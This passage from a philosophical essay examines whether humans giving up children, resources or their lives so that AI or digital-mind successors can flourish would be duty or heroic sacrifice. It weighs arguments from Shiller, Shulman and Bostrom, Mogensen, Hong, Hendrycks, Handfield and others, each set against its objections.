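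Even the stronger right would cover only part of what Shiller wants people to give up. It would let them have children, but it would not determine how much land and energy those children could use. If artificial creatures could do far more with those resources, a couple might be free to have a child and still have a duty to hand over much of what they had meant to leave to that child. The right also belongs to individuals, while Shiller is describing what would be good for the species to do.

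Benn argues that an act can also be optional because it exceeds a person's share of a group's burden. If four flatmates take turns washing up, one who does another's turn goes beyond her duty, even though it takes her only ten minutes. Likewise, if making room for the successors required the human population to halve, a couple who had no children might do more than their share. Their act would be supererogatory, but humanity as a whole could still have a duty to shrink.

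### Whether anyone would benefit

People might instead escape the dilemma because they have only weak reasons to benefit beings who would not otherwise exist. This idea raises the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a government uses up its country's oil, and life there is poorer two centuries later. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so nobody alive there two centuries later would have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made them worse off, yet most people think it is wrong.

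The same reasoning applies to benefits. Suppose the next generation could be either a billion humans with 60 units of well-being each or a billion artificial creatures with 90. The artificial generation would have 30 billion more units in total, but no individual would be 30 units better off, because nobody would exist in both futures.

On one common view, people benefit from an act only if it makes them better off than they would have been without it. The artificial creatures would have had no level of well-being if nobody had made them, so making them does not leave them better off. On this view, replacement benefits nobody, while those who gave up having children would bear a loss. Heyd requires a supererogatory act to aim at someone else's good, so their sacrifice would not qualify, even if they were sincere and brave.

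Other philosophers hold that a good life benefits whoever lives it, even if not existing would have been no worse for them. As Shiller notes, whoever gets a worthwhile life because of our choice would then benefit from it, whether they are artificial creatures or the humans who might have been born instead. According to Rueda, R. M. Hare went further and argued that we can harm possible beings by not creating them, if their lives would have been good. David Benatar rejects this because, if nobody is created, nobody exists to be deprived of anything.

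One future may also be better than another without being better for anyone in it. Shiller leaves open what explains our obligations to future generations, and this impersonal view would support his principle. Someone who gave up having children only to make the world better in this sense would not meet Heyd's condition, but she could meet Archer's looser one, which requires only a moral intention.

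Many people also accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that a couple have a strong moral reason not to have a child they know would live in constant agony, but no comparable moral reason to have one they know would be happy. Applied to machines, this means that the happiness of possible successors gives nobody a reason to make way for them, while the risk that they would suffer counts fully against creating them. A milder version adds that people who are going to create someone anyway should create whoever would live best. Under that version, people planning to have children might have a reason to choose artificial ones, but they would do nothing wrong if they had neither.

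The reasons to create happy beings might be weak. Suppose the well-being of those who would not otherwise exist counts for a tenth as much as other people's. In the earlier calculation, each generation of successors would then add 0.2 units instead of 2, and people could turn down a future of up to 2,525 generations instead of 252. Replacement would be optional in many more cases, but it would also be less worth doing. If the weight were zero, there would be no reason to do it for the successors' sake.

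Shiller could reply that this discount also makes it hard to explain why heating the planet is wrong. If nobody gains when we create successors who are better off, then nobody loses when we create descendants who are worse off. Warming might still be wrong because anyone who creates people must make sure they can have a decent life. Severe warming would break that rule, but having ordinary human children would not, even if machines would live better. However, the rule would allow milder warming that still left everyone with a decent life, and many people think such warming would be wrong too.

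### Heirs for a doomed humanity

Under Shiller's plan, people give up a future they could have had. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine people who have no such future, because runaway climate change or an incurable virus is slowly making the Earth uninhabitable. They would give up only labour and materials to build artificial heirs.

Lavazza and Vilaça borrow the philosopher Guy Kahane's argument that if nothing beyond the Earth has intrinsic value, then life here matters on a cosmic scale, and its end might be the end of all value in the universe. They would try to save part of that value by building humanoid robots, some of which would learn to reproduce the voices, memories, tastes and affections of particular people. The robots would probably not be conscious, so they would preserve only part of what made human life valuable, but they might later restart life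 from chemical components and so bring back conscious beings. Because people would struggle to agree on which traits and individuals to copy, Lavazza and Vilaça suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose.

In the commentary *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) describes the proposal as a kind of insurance policy and worries that it accepts extinction too quickly. The effort might do more good if people spent it on preventing extinction. AI itself could destroy humanity, and a hostile superintelligence might stop the successors from being built. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of completed successors might be able to defeat it. Erler replies that a network able to do that should also be able to save humanity.

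Erler also doubts that unconscious heirs would be worth much. Few people would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they gained encyclopaedic knowledge or played the piano brilliantly. He asks whether there is much value in a world of programs like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, that keep improving at science and art with no conscious observer. He thinks we would have much stronger reasons to create conscious heirs.

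Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, answer that people can work to prevent extinction and insure against it at the same time. They oppose creating successors to hasten the end of an imperfect species. They also suggest that successors might combine silicon with lab-grown human brain tissue, which could bring them closer to having value of their own.

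Preventing extinction and creating heirs are compatible projects, but they may compete for money. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, and the same budget could either reduce it to 9 per cent or pay for heirs who would preserve some of humanity's value if extinction came. Prevention would save, on average, 1 per cent of that value. The heirs would be needed only one time in ten, so they would be the better investment only if they preserved more than a tenth of humanity's value. If Erler is right that unconscious machines have little value, prevention is probably the better use of the money, and his doubt about machine consciousness strengthens his complaint about wasted effort.

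Conscious heirs with good lives would be worth more, but a doomed generation would then find it harder to argue that building them was optional, because it would lose little by building them and could not save humanity by refusing. It might still have no duty to build them if nobody benefits from being created. Someone who spent her last healthy year building heirs instead of being with her family would make a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than someone who gave up having children when humanity could have gone on.

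## Giving everything to digital minds that gain more from it

Shiller assumed that artificial creatures would have significantly better lives than humans. Some digital minds (minds that run on computers) might gain thousands of times as much well-being as a human from the same energy and materials. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. People could step aside for such beings by giving up resources, but if they gave up everything, they would also lose their lives.

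The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined something similar in 1974. His "utility monster" gains far more from each sacrifice than others lose by making it, and he thought it absurd that utilitarians should have to sacrifice everyone to it. Derek Parfit found it hard to picture a life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life, but he pointed out that a huge number of lives would have the same effect. Shulman and Bostrom think both kinds of monster could exist.

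### Why digital minds might gain so much

Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more from resources than humans do. Some of these depend on the minds being numerous and needing few resources. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software exactly, so a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Digital minds would also need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

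Other changes would make each life richer. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Engineers could also leave out boredom, which stops humans from enjoying the same thing for long. More speculatively, they could create pleasures as intense as the worst pains. A few moments in a fire can stop an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much, so evolution may have produced pains more extreme than any pleasure.

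The remaining possibilities depend more on what well-being is. If it is getting what one wants, a designer could build a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied, or one whose desires are stronger than any human's. If it is knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds might have more of each. Shulman and Bostrom add that it would be a coincidence if human size were the most efficient size for a mind.

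*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises doubts about several of these claims. A mind that never tired of one pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life if a good one needs variety. The post also points out that many digital minds could have a great deal of well-being in total even if none were more efficient than a human. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that only one of the nine has to work. The low cost of living is the hardest to dismiss because it matters on almost any theory of well-being, but they offer little evidence of how low it would be.

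### A duty to let humanity perish

According to total utilitarianism, people must always do whatever produces the greatest sum of well-being. So if every unit of energy does more good when super-beneficiaries use it, people must give them all of it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on this theory we ought to "let humanity perish" once humans are no longer useful to the super-beneficiaries.

Many other moral theories do not require this. Shulman and Bostrom say that deontological theories, which recognise rights and duties that do not depend on producing the best results, often treat giving away one's own possessions as good but not required, and giving away other people's as wrong.

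But property rights might not protect people for long. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income after AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds have an equal claim to it and multiply quickly, equal payments would soon be too small to keep a human alive. If the government instead gave equal weight to everyone's benefit, most of the money would go to the minds that were cheapest to run, because the sum that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

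The forum post's reply is that governments already pay disabled people more because they need more, and that few people think this unfair. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, also accept that two beings with the same moral status may deserve different treatment. But paying by need works only while there is enough to meet everyone's needs, so governments would probably also have to limit how fast digital minds could copy themselves.

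### Twelve thousand lives for one

Under Scheffler's prerogative, people may multiply their own losses by M when weighing them against the good they could do. Suppose that 8.3 billion people would die if they gave everything to super-beneficiaries, who would gain the equivalent of 100 trillion human lives, or about 12,048 for each life lost. If each person's resources would support an equal share of that gain, someone who refuses saves her own life but forgoes a net good of about 12,047 lives. She may refuse if M is at least that large. If M is smaller, dying for the successors is a duty rather than a heroic sacrifice.

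An M of 12,047 is very generous. It would let Urmson's soldier take cover while 12,000 comrades died, and let someone refuse to take a one-in-12,000 risk of death to save a stranger's life.

If there is only a 1 per cent chance that digital minds have any well-being, the expected gain falls to about 120 lives for each one lost. But the gain could be far greater than 100 trillion lives, because nothing in the argument limits how many minds there could be or how long they could last.

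In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that no plausible M is large enough to outweigh numbers of this kind. He is discussing the duty to prevent human extinction, not the replacement of humanity, but the same arithmetic applies. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people, at least 10¹⁶ people could still be born. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, on average, 100 million lives. Someone may refuse to die to achieve a slightly larger reduction only if she may value her own life above the lives of 100 million strangers.

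Mogensen adds a 1 per cent chance that our descendants settle other star systems and include minds that run on computers. On figures he takes from Bostrom, reducing the risk by one billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10²⁰ lives.

One could accept an M above 10²⁰ and say that a number isn't unreasonable just because it is large. Mogensen replies that the same M applies to small risks. A person could then refuse to save ten billion people if doing so carried a one-in-ten-billion chance of dying, which is much less than the risk of an ordinary drive to the supermarket. An M large enough to make dying for the far future optional therefore makes almost everything else optional too.

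Utilitarianism can demand this much even when there is no emergency, Mogensen argues. He is answering the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, who defends utilitarianism by arguing that its demands are extreme because so many people's vital interests are under threat. In Mogensen's economic model, everyone in a generation is equally rich and nobody is in distress. Yet if savings earn 4 per cent and the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent in each period, people who want the greatest total well-being must save about 97.5 per cent of everything they produce. Super-beneficiaries could likewise have enormous claims on us even if they were already living in bliss.

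### A limit on what anyone must lose

A defender of heroic sacrifice could give up the multiplier and say that nobody has to accept certain losses, such as death, however much good would result. This permission would hold no matter how large the successors' gains became. It also avoids Mogensen's supermarket problem, since a one-in-ten-billion risk of death is a much smaller loss than death.

The limit would have to apply to the total a person gives over a lifetime. Suppose that a new group of super-beneficiaries appears every month and asks a woman for 1 per cent of whatever she has left. Each request is small, but if she grants them all, after twenty years she will have about 9 per cent of her original wealth. If the limit applied only to each separate sacrifice, she could end up with almost nothing without ever reaching it.

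This approach would also allow the soldier to take cover even if the grenade would set off a bomb that killed everyone else on Earth. Many people would think he had done something terrible, though it is less clear that anyone could have demanded his death. And even if nobody has to give up their life or a decent standard of living, a billionaire could still have a duty to give most of her fortune to super-beneficiaries.

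### Successors who may never exist

The discount for possible beings that could keep Shiller's replacement optional might also apply to super-beneficiaries who have not been created yet. Mogensen (2019) argues in *Staking our future* that waiting to conceive, so that a different child has a better life, can be better without being obligatory. Similarly, people might have a good reason to create super-beneficiaries but no duty to do so.

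If M is 100, people may refuse in the case of 12,048 lives for one only if the well-being of possible beings counts for only about 0.8 per cent as much as that of existing people. Discounting their well-being that steeply would make it even harder to explain why heating the planet is wrong.

The discount also disappears once the super-beneficiaries exist. Shulman and Bostrom note that these minds could then gain from our resources like anyone else. For example, an existing digital mind could use extra hardware to run faster and so have more years of experience. People could be free not to create super-beneficiaries and yet have a duty to give them everything if someone else created them. The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats a danger of this kind as a reason not to create beings with greater claims than ours.

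### Refusing to add up the gains

People could also compare their own loss with each digital mind's gain, without adding the gains together. Suppose the 100 trillion lives' worth of well-being went to 100 trillion minds, one life's worth each. No mind would gain more than a person would lose by dying, so none would have a stronger claim than that person, and she could refuse.

Curran's *Longtermism and aggregation* uses doubts about adding up different people's claims to argue against longtermism, the view that we have compelling reasons to focus on improving the very far future. Efforts to prevent catastrophes usually give each future person only a tiny chance of benefiting, so each has a very weak claim on our help.

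Curran's doubts about adding up lives concern what people ought to do, not which outcome is best, and this fits the idea of heroic sacrifice. The soldier's act can be better than taking cover and still optional if adding up lives makes sense for judging outcomes but does not create duties. If adding up lives made no sense at all, his act would be no better than taking cover and so could not be supererogatory.

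However, this defence works only if the gains are spread thinly. If the same resources supported ten minds instead of 12,000, and each gained 1,200 lives' worth of well-being, each would have a much stronger claim than the person who had to die. The forum post's distinction between efficient individuals and large populations matters here because copying minds increases the number of claims, while greater speed or more intense pleasure makes each claim stronger.

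Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a digital mind is a new person or the same person running twice. If a thousand copies are one person, even someone who refuses to add up the gains of different people may add up the copies' gains, because they all belong to the same person.

### Keeping one part in ten thousand

A compromise may serve both humans and digital minds well. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives humans all the resources, B gives super-beneficiaries all of them, and C gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They say that C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and suggest that it may be more than 90 per cent as good as A for humans, because digital workers would make the economy much larger.

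To check whether the humans' share is as trivial as it looks from the first figure, suppose that super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, and that well-being is proportional to resources. One unit is the well-being humans would get from all the resources.

| Policy | Humans' share | Humans' well-being | Super-beneficiaries' well-being | Total |
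|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 9,999 | 9,999.0001 |
| B | 0% | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Choosing C instead of B loses 0.9999 units of well-being. That is only about 0.01 per cent of the total, but it is nearly as much as humans could get from all the resources in the world. A total utilitarian who thinks it would be terrible to lose a flourishing human civilisation should think it almost as bad to let humans keep 0.01 per cent of the resources. If super-beneficiaries were a million times as efficient as humans, letting humans keep the same share would lose nearly 100 units, still about 0.01 per cent of the total.

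Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as a compromise, partly because we might be wrong about morality and partly because humans and digital minds may have to bargain with each other. They do not claim that a strict utilitarian would choose C if B were certain.

The calculation changes if people need only a small share to live well. In the table, humans get almost nothing from 0.01 per cent of the resources, which conflicts with the claim that this share might be 90 per cent as good for them as having everything. Shulman and Bostrom do not explain the 90 per cent figure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests they rely on diminishing returns, since people who are already very rich gain little from more wealth.

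If humans get 0.9 units from their 0.01 per cent, policy C produces 9,999.9 units. If they gave up that last share, they would lose 0.9 units and super-beneficiaries would gain 1, so keeping it forgoes a net good of only 0.1. If humanity is treated as one person, it may keep the share as long as M is at least 0.12, which is hardly any prerogative. But refusing to move from A to C would save humans 0.1 units and forgo a net good of 9,998.9, so they may refuse only if M is nearly 100,000.

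On these numbers, people could have a duty to give up almost all their resources and still be free to keep enough to live on. Giving up the rest, and their lives with it, would be heroic. Shulman and Bostrom do not draw this conclusion, and it depends on how quickly people stop gaining from extra resources. According to the forum post, Bostrom once suggested that a future civilisation might invent new ways for humans to be happy that take a lot of resources. But even if 0.01 per cent of resources gave humans only half of what they could gain from having everything, an M of 1 would be enough for them to keep that share.

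### The all-or-nothing problem

A gift that falls short of the best can be harder to justify than giving nothing. In a case from the philosopher Joe Horton, two children are about to die. You can do nothing, or you can sacrifice both your arms to save either one child or both. Doing nothing seems permissible, because losing your arms is such a great sacrifice. Saving only one child seems wrong, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. But if people ought to do something permissible rather than something wrong, then anyone who is not going to save both children ought to let both die.

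Parfit (1996) had used a similar example, in which saving a stranger from losing an arm by bearing a great but smaller harm yourself would be admirable but not required. He then added the option of saving both of the stranger's arms by bearing the same harm. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains Horton's case by saying that the prerogative protects only the rescuer's interest in keeping her arms, so once she gives them up, nothing excuses her from saving both children.

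*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, an article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, offers a solution based on conditional permissions. Saving only one child is wrong, because you should save both or neither. But if you are not going to save both, you may save one or do nothing. A rescuer who won't save both is therefore not required to let both die.

Policy C does not raise Horton's problem as long as humans gain something from the share they keep. Giving that share away would be a further sacrifice, whereas saving the second child requires none. The problem would arise if people kept energy that nobody would ever use. They would be like the rescuer who gives up her arms but saves only one child. Even so, if they were not willing to give everything, a partial gift would be permissible and would do more good than no gift.

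Horton's case has an awkward implication for ordinary charity. Suppose a woman is going to give away her savings and will lose the same amount whoever receives them. That loss would justify keeping the money, but it doesn't justify giving it to poor humans instead of super-beneficiaries who would gain 10,000 times as much. She would need another reason to favour humans. She might say that helping them is one of the projects her life is built around, since Scheffler's prerogative covers projects too.

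### Why total replacement might not be better

The argument so far assumes that a world of super-beneficiaries with no humans is the best outcome. If it is not, giving everything to them fails the first test of a supererogatory act, that it must make things better. In *Group prioritarianism*, Hong (2024) looks for a theory on which only well-being matters but human extinction would still make things worse.

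Hong begins by showing how hard this is. Suppose that the resources used by one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. If every such replacement makes the world better, then replacing a population of a hundred humans one at a time leads to a world with no humans that is better than all the earlier ones. Hong finds that, according to most theories, each replacement does make the world better. Total and average well-being both rise. Ordinary prioritarianism, which gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, also counts each replacement as an improvement, because ten very happy minds still add more value than one human.

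Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off groups as well. He asks whether we should build a shopping mall that would benefit a thousand people slightly but wipe out the last polar bears. Many people would say no, even if the mall produced more well-being. Hong explains this by saying that well-being matters more when it goes to a group that has less of it. He adds up the well-being within each group, applies a function that rises more and more slowly, and then adds the results:

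value = g(well-being of super-beneficiaries) + g(well-being of humans).

If g is the square root and super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the best division gives humans one part in 10,001, or about 0.01 per cent, which is almost exactly Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. If g is the natural logarithm, humans should get about half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

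The two functions also differ in how bad it would be for humans to get nothing. With the square root, and humans' well-being from all resources again set at 1, giving everything to super-beneficiaries scores √10,000, or 100, while the best division scores about 100.005. Extinction would be worse by only about one part in 20,000, so a small practical advantage could again make extinction the better outcome. With the logarithm, the value falls without limit as humans' share approaches zero, so no gain to the super-beneficiaries could make up for losing humanity. Hong does not say which function is correct, though the strength of his defence depends on it.

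Under group prioritarianism, individuals can still be heroes. If humans hold half the resources and g is the square root, someone who gives her share to super-beneficiaries makes the world better. Such gifts keep helping until humans hold only about 0.01 per cent of the resources.

The theory also needs a way to decide what counts as a group. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If there were 999 such groups and g were the logarithm, humans would get a thousandth of the resources instead of half. Hong admits he has no complete account of groups. To stop people from improving the world merely by creating new groups, he says that populations with different groups cannot be ranked against each other. It follows that there is no reason to create super-beneficiaries in the first place. It also follows that oppressing people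 until they form a separate group does not make the world worse overall, and Hong calls such consequences unsavoury.

### Weighing well-being by connection

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) rejects the impartial standard itself. It argues that a person is a pattern of memories, relationships, values and history, and that other people carry parts of that pattern too. A woman's husband may carry much of hers and a stranger very little. On this view, she should value each being's well-being, w, in proportion to its connectedness to her, c, and choose whatever maximizes the sum of c × w. An egoist gives everyone else a connectedness of zero, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same connectedness.

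Communities have patterns as well, made up of their laws, shared memories and local history. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a machine that feels thousands of times more bliss than humans can. A utilitarian might have to say yes, but Hendrycks says no because the machine has no connection to the community the mayor is supposed to serve.

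Hendrycks also argues that huge numbers of new minds could not outweigh an existing community. Beings that carry the same piece of a pattern divide the credit for it, so a trillion similar newcomers together count for no more than the piece they share. He proves that adding barely happy strangers would make things worse, because they would take some of the credit from happier people.

This proof does not cover super-beneficiaries, who would be happier than the people they replaced. Dividing the credit limits the effect of population size, but not of extreme happiness. Suppose that everyone in a community has a well-being of 1, so the community scores 1. Digital minds then replace them all and carry only 1 per cent of the old pattern, perhaps because they learned from human writing. If each digital mind has a well-being of 0.1, the new world scores 0.001. If each has a well-being of 10,000,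 it scores 100, which makes replacement a hundred times better.

Hendrycks could reply that general knowledge shared by almost everyone should not count as part of a community's pattern, so the newcomers' connectedness would be zero. Their happiness would then never justify replacing anyone. But their suffering would count for nothing either, and it is hard to believe that the agony of a trillion strangers would not matter.

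Scheffler merely permits partiality, whereas Hendrycks, in eigenism, treats it as the ideal. On his view, a person should give way if doing so would increase the total of connected well-being, and refuse if it would reduce that total. Someone who had spent her life among digital minds might therefore be required to make a sacrifice for them that a stranger ought to refuse.

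## The last generation, and ending a lineage by having no children

People could also make way for successors by ceasing to have children, which Shiller recommends doing gradually. This could be a very large sacrifice for the last people alive, who might not have chosen it, though it may seem modest because people would keep their own lives.

### An end that will come anyway

Handfield, in *A good exit*, points out that humanity will end whatever anyone does, so people can only choose between an earlier end and a later one. In about five billion years the Sun will swell and engulf the Earth, which will have become too hot for life millions of years earlier. People who moved to other stars would eventually face the same problem, and in the end the universe will run out of usable energy.

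Seen this way, some common reasons to regret extinction look weak. Great paintings will eventually decay whether or not humanity goes extinct. Handfield imagines a meteorite that kills everyone, and finds it very hard to believe that it would be worth one person taking a hard kick in the shins to make the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence last a while longer with nobody there to see them. He also doubts that a long history is better in itself than a short one containing the same number of equally good lives.

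Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, likewise argues that, from an impersonal standpoint, it makes no obvious difference when humanity ends. It is tragic when a person dies young because a human life has a usual shape. The history of a species has no usual shape, so if humanity disappeared tomorrow, our time would turn out to have been its old age, and its end would not be premature.

Handfield and Lenman think the date matters mainly to the people who would be the last.

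### What the last people lose

Lenman compares the last generation's loss to that of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they can't. The last generation would find that nobody would carry on its institutions, causes and discoveries.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks how you would feel if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Most people would be dismayed, although the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. Some of that dismay would be for friends and children who would be killed. To exclude that concern, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for twenty-five years. Everyone in the novel could live to old age, but people sink into apathy and despair.

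Scheffler thinks that many activities would seem less worthwhile in such a world. Cancer researchers would lose heart, because a cure might take decades and there would soon be no patients. Writers would have no future readers. People who keep up a religious or national tradition do so partly to hand it on. More tentatively, he suggests that even a novel or a good meal might mean less to us if human history were about to stop. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people would lose confidence in much of what they do. By "afterlife" he means only that other people live on after we die.

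If he is right, human selfishness has a surprising limit. Nobody treats it as an emergency that everyone alive today will be dead in little more than a century, but people in the infertile world would despair because future strangers will never be born.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin, since it comes from imagination and a novel, as Scheffler admits. James's characters also have the practical worry that nobody younger will look after them when they are old. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that people would stop caring about things they value for their own sake. Perhaps people who had always known they were the last would mind less than people who found out in middle age. But Scheffler thinks it at least as plausible that those who had always known would never have any confidence to lose. The conjecture is most convincing for projects such as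 cancer research, which plainly need a future, and least convincing for music and food.

Artificial successors might continue some of what people had begun, whereas the asteroid and the infertility leave no one to take over. Handfield says that people can gain from later achievements even if another species produces them, as long as there is cultural continuity. If distant, unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped for, our lives would be no better for it. By that standard, successors who learned mathematics from humans and went on proving theorems could spare the last mathematicians much of their loss. The last cancer researchers would gain less from successors who could not get cancer, and machines could not continue a tradition of human parents teaching human children at all.

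Something might be lost even if the successors did everything better. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people have a reason to keep the valuable things they have, even if they could replace them with more valuable ones. Handfield accepts that this may be a reason to regret extinction, but thinks other reasons can outweigh it.

### A conflict between generations

Handfield sets out the last generation's loss in a simple model. The well-being of generation i, if there are n generations in all, is

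wᵢ(n) = pᵢ + sᵢ(n).

A generation produces and enjoys private goods itself, and it gains shared goods when later generations continue its projects. Suppose each generation has 60 units of private goods and gains 20 units of shared goods if another generation follows. If there are three generations, the first two have 80 units each and the third has 60. Adding a fourth raises the third to 80 but leaves the fourth with 60, so postponing extinction moves the loss to a later generation without removing it.

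Even so, every generation has a reason to postpone ending the lineage. It would gain 20 units by having children, and the children could not complain of being made worse off, since otherwise they would never have existed. Handfield calls these reasons partial, but grants that an impartial observer would also give them some weight.

Handfield assumes only that it is better for people to exist if their lives would be good enough, and not to exist if their lives would be wretched enough. Eventually, as the Earth or some later home becomes uninhabitable, every future life will be wretched. Suppose the next generation would have −50 units each. The present generation would still gain 20 units by having children, but the world would be better if they had none.

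Handfield expects people to be slow to notice when it is time to go, because each generation feels its own loss keenly. He writes that it may take "great moral courage" to see it.

### If there is a reason but no duty

When he summarises the paper, Handfield describes a conflict between partial duties to live on and an impartial duty to end the species. In the argument itself he speaks mostly of reasons, and he says that having another generation may be permissible even when it makes things worse. Whether ending the species could be heroic depends on whether he means a duty or only a reason. If people have an overriding duty to end it, those who go childless are doing what they must, though they give up a great deal. If they have only a reason, they may choose whether to have children, and going without is more than anyone could demand of them.

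In the example, having no children would spare the next generation 50 units of misery but leave the present generation 20 units worse off, a net good of 30. Scheffler's prerogative would let people refuse to give up those 20 units if M were at least 1.5. But the prerogative needs a separate rule against harming others to protect oneself, and creating a wretched child to keep one's own projects going seems to break that rule. Handfield notes that if creating such people harms them, extinction may be compulsory.

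Most people who want AI to inherit the future cannot use this argument for a duty, because they usually claim that human children would have decent lives and that artificial successors would have better ones. If so, a couple would harm nobody by having a human child. The impartial reason to step aside would then be only that it does more good, and people could heroically act on that reason or decline to. Handfield does not discuss AI, but his argument supports a duty most strongly when there is misery to prevent, and much less when there is only extra happiness to create.

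Artificial successors could make human life miserable by taking the land and energy that people need. A couple might then have a strong reason not to have children. But whoever built the successors could hardly use that misery to prove that the couple had a duty to make way, since the builders would have caused it.

Handfield also describes the opposite conflict, in which people would rather have no heirs than hateful ones, even though those heirs would enjoy their lives. He thinks this is less likely, because culture rarely changes so sharply from one generation to the next, and people with such alien values might not count as our cultural descendants. A sharp break is easier to imagine with artificial successors. People could then have partial reasons to resist being replaced by beings whose existence would make the world better.

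### Whose lineage it is

A person who has no children gives up her own descendants, but her lineage also includes her ancestors and living relatives. She can end her parents' line by herself only if she is an only child, and her parents may then grieve for the grandchildren they will never have. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, argues that relatives' wishes and a community's expectations do not justify overriding someone's decision not to have children. A husband who has promised his wife children is in a different position, because his promise gives her a claim on him.

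Parents cannot give up their existing children's chance to have children. A couple with a ten-year-old daughter may decide to stop at one, but only she can decide whether the line ends with her. Her parents also have duties to her that limit what they may give to AI successors.

We might also owe something to earlier generations, who fought wars and went hungry so that those who came after would live better. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that humanity would wrong these people if it caused its own extinction, even by a unanimous decision, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

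Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, although he has no duty to do so and it shortens his life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most people think Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that a heroic sacrifice can create a duty for whoever benefits from it.

Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that people can betray someone's trust only if they have agreed to something, and nobody made an agreement with their ancestors. If a man gives his neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will save it for their children's education, she thinks they do not betray him by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours do betray his trust, but may be justified. The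 gift gives them a reason to make the most of it, and the agent-centred prerogative lets them put their own lives first.

This reply keeps the idea of a debt to the dead but makes the debt quite weak. Kaczmarek and Beard say that nobody can oblige another person to make a bigger sacrifice than they made themselves, and that our obligations to the past should broadly fit our interests and our idea of a good life. If so, a woman who does not want children could hardly owe them to her great-grandfather. One couple's choice not to have children would also waste very little of what earlier generations gave, as long as billions of other people had them.

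Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from being created, which many of its intended readers deny. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that most of us are grateful to those who prevented a nuclear war in the twentieth century, even though many of us would never have been born if one had happened, and so cannot say we would have been worse off. This gratitude makes their assumption plausible, but we might instead be grateful for what those people did for the world as a whole.

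They say the wrong lies in ignoring the reasons a sacrifice creates, not in going against the wishes of the person who made it. They do not discuss what this implies for AI. If artificial successors could make more of our ancestors' sacrifices than human descendants could, the debt to the dead would be a reason to step aside. People who think the dead wanted grandchildren, and that this matters, will find that conclusion hard to accept.

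### How having no children differs from dying

Someone who dies early loses years she would have lived, but on a common view a child who is never conceived loses nothing. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, the view that acts are wrong if they break principles nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction can be wrong because it brings pain, early death or psychological trauma to people who exist, but not because it prevents other people from being born. Universal childlessness would then be wrong only if it caused enough distress, whereas killing people would be wrong in itself. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenge her exclusion of people who are never born.

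Choosing to die can also break duties to others. Häyry denies that the stockbrokers who killed themselves in the Wall Street Crash of 1929, leaving their families destitute, had an unquestioned right to die. A woman who chooses not to have children has no such dependants, and she has years in which to change her mind.

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded by the American activist Les Knight in 1991, relies on the same distinction. Its motto is "May we live long and die out". It asks people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover, and it opposes killing. Its members want to benefit wild animals and plants, and Heyd's conditions for supererogation allow beneficiaries that are not human. But unlike the possible machines that other volunteers might make way for, these animals and plants already exist, and people are harming them.

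### Häyry's case for an exit

The title of Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* suggests an argument for a duty to end humanity. Häyry starts from negative utilitarianism, a theory on which people should reduce what is bad in life and happiness does not count. His version counts as bad the frustration of two basic needs, not to suffer and to run one's own life. Critics objected that older versions, which counted only suffering, would require us to end all sentient life.

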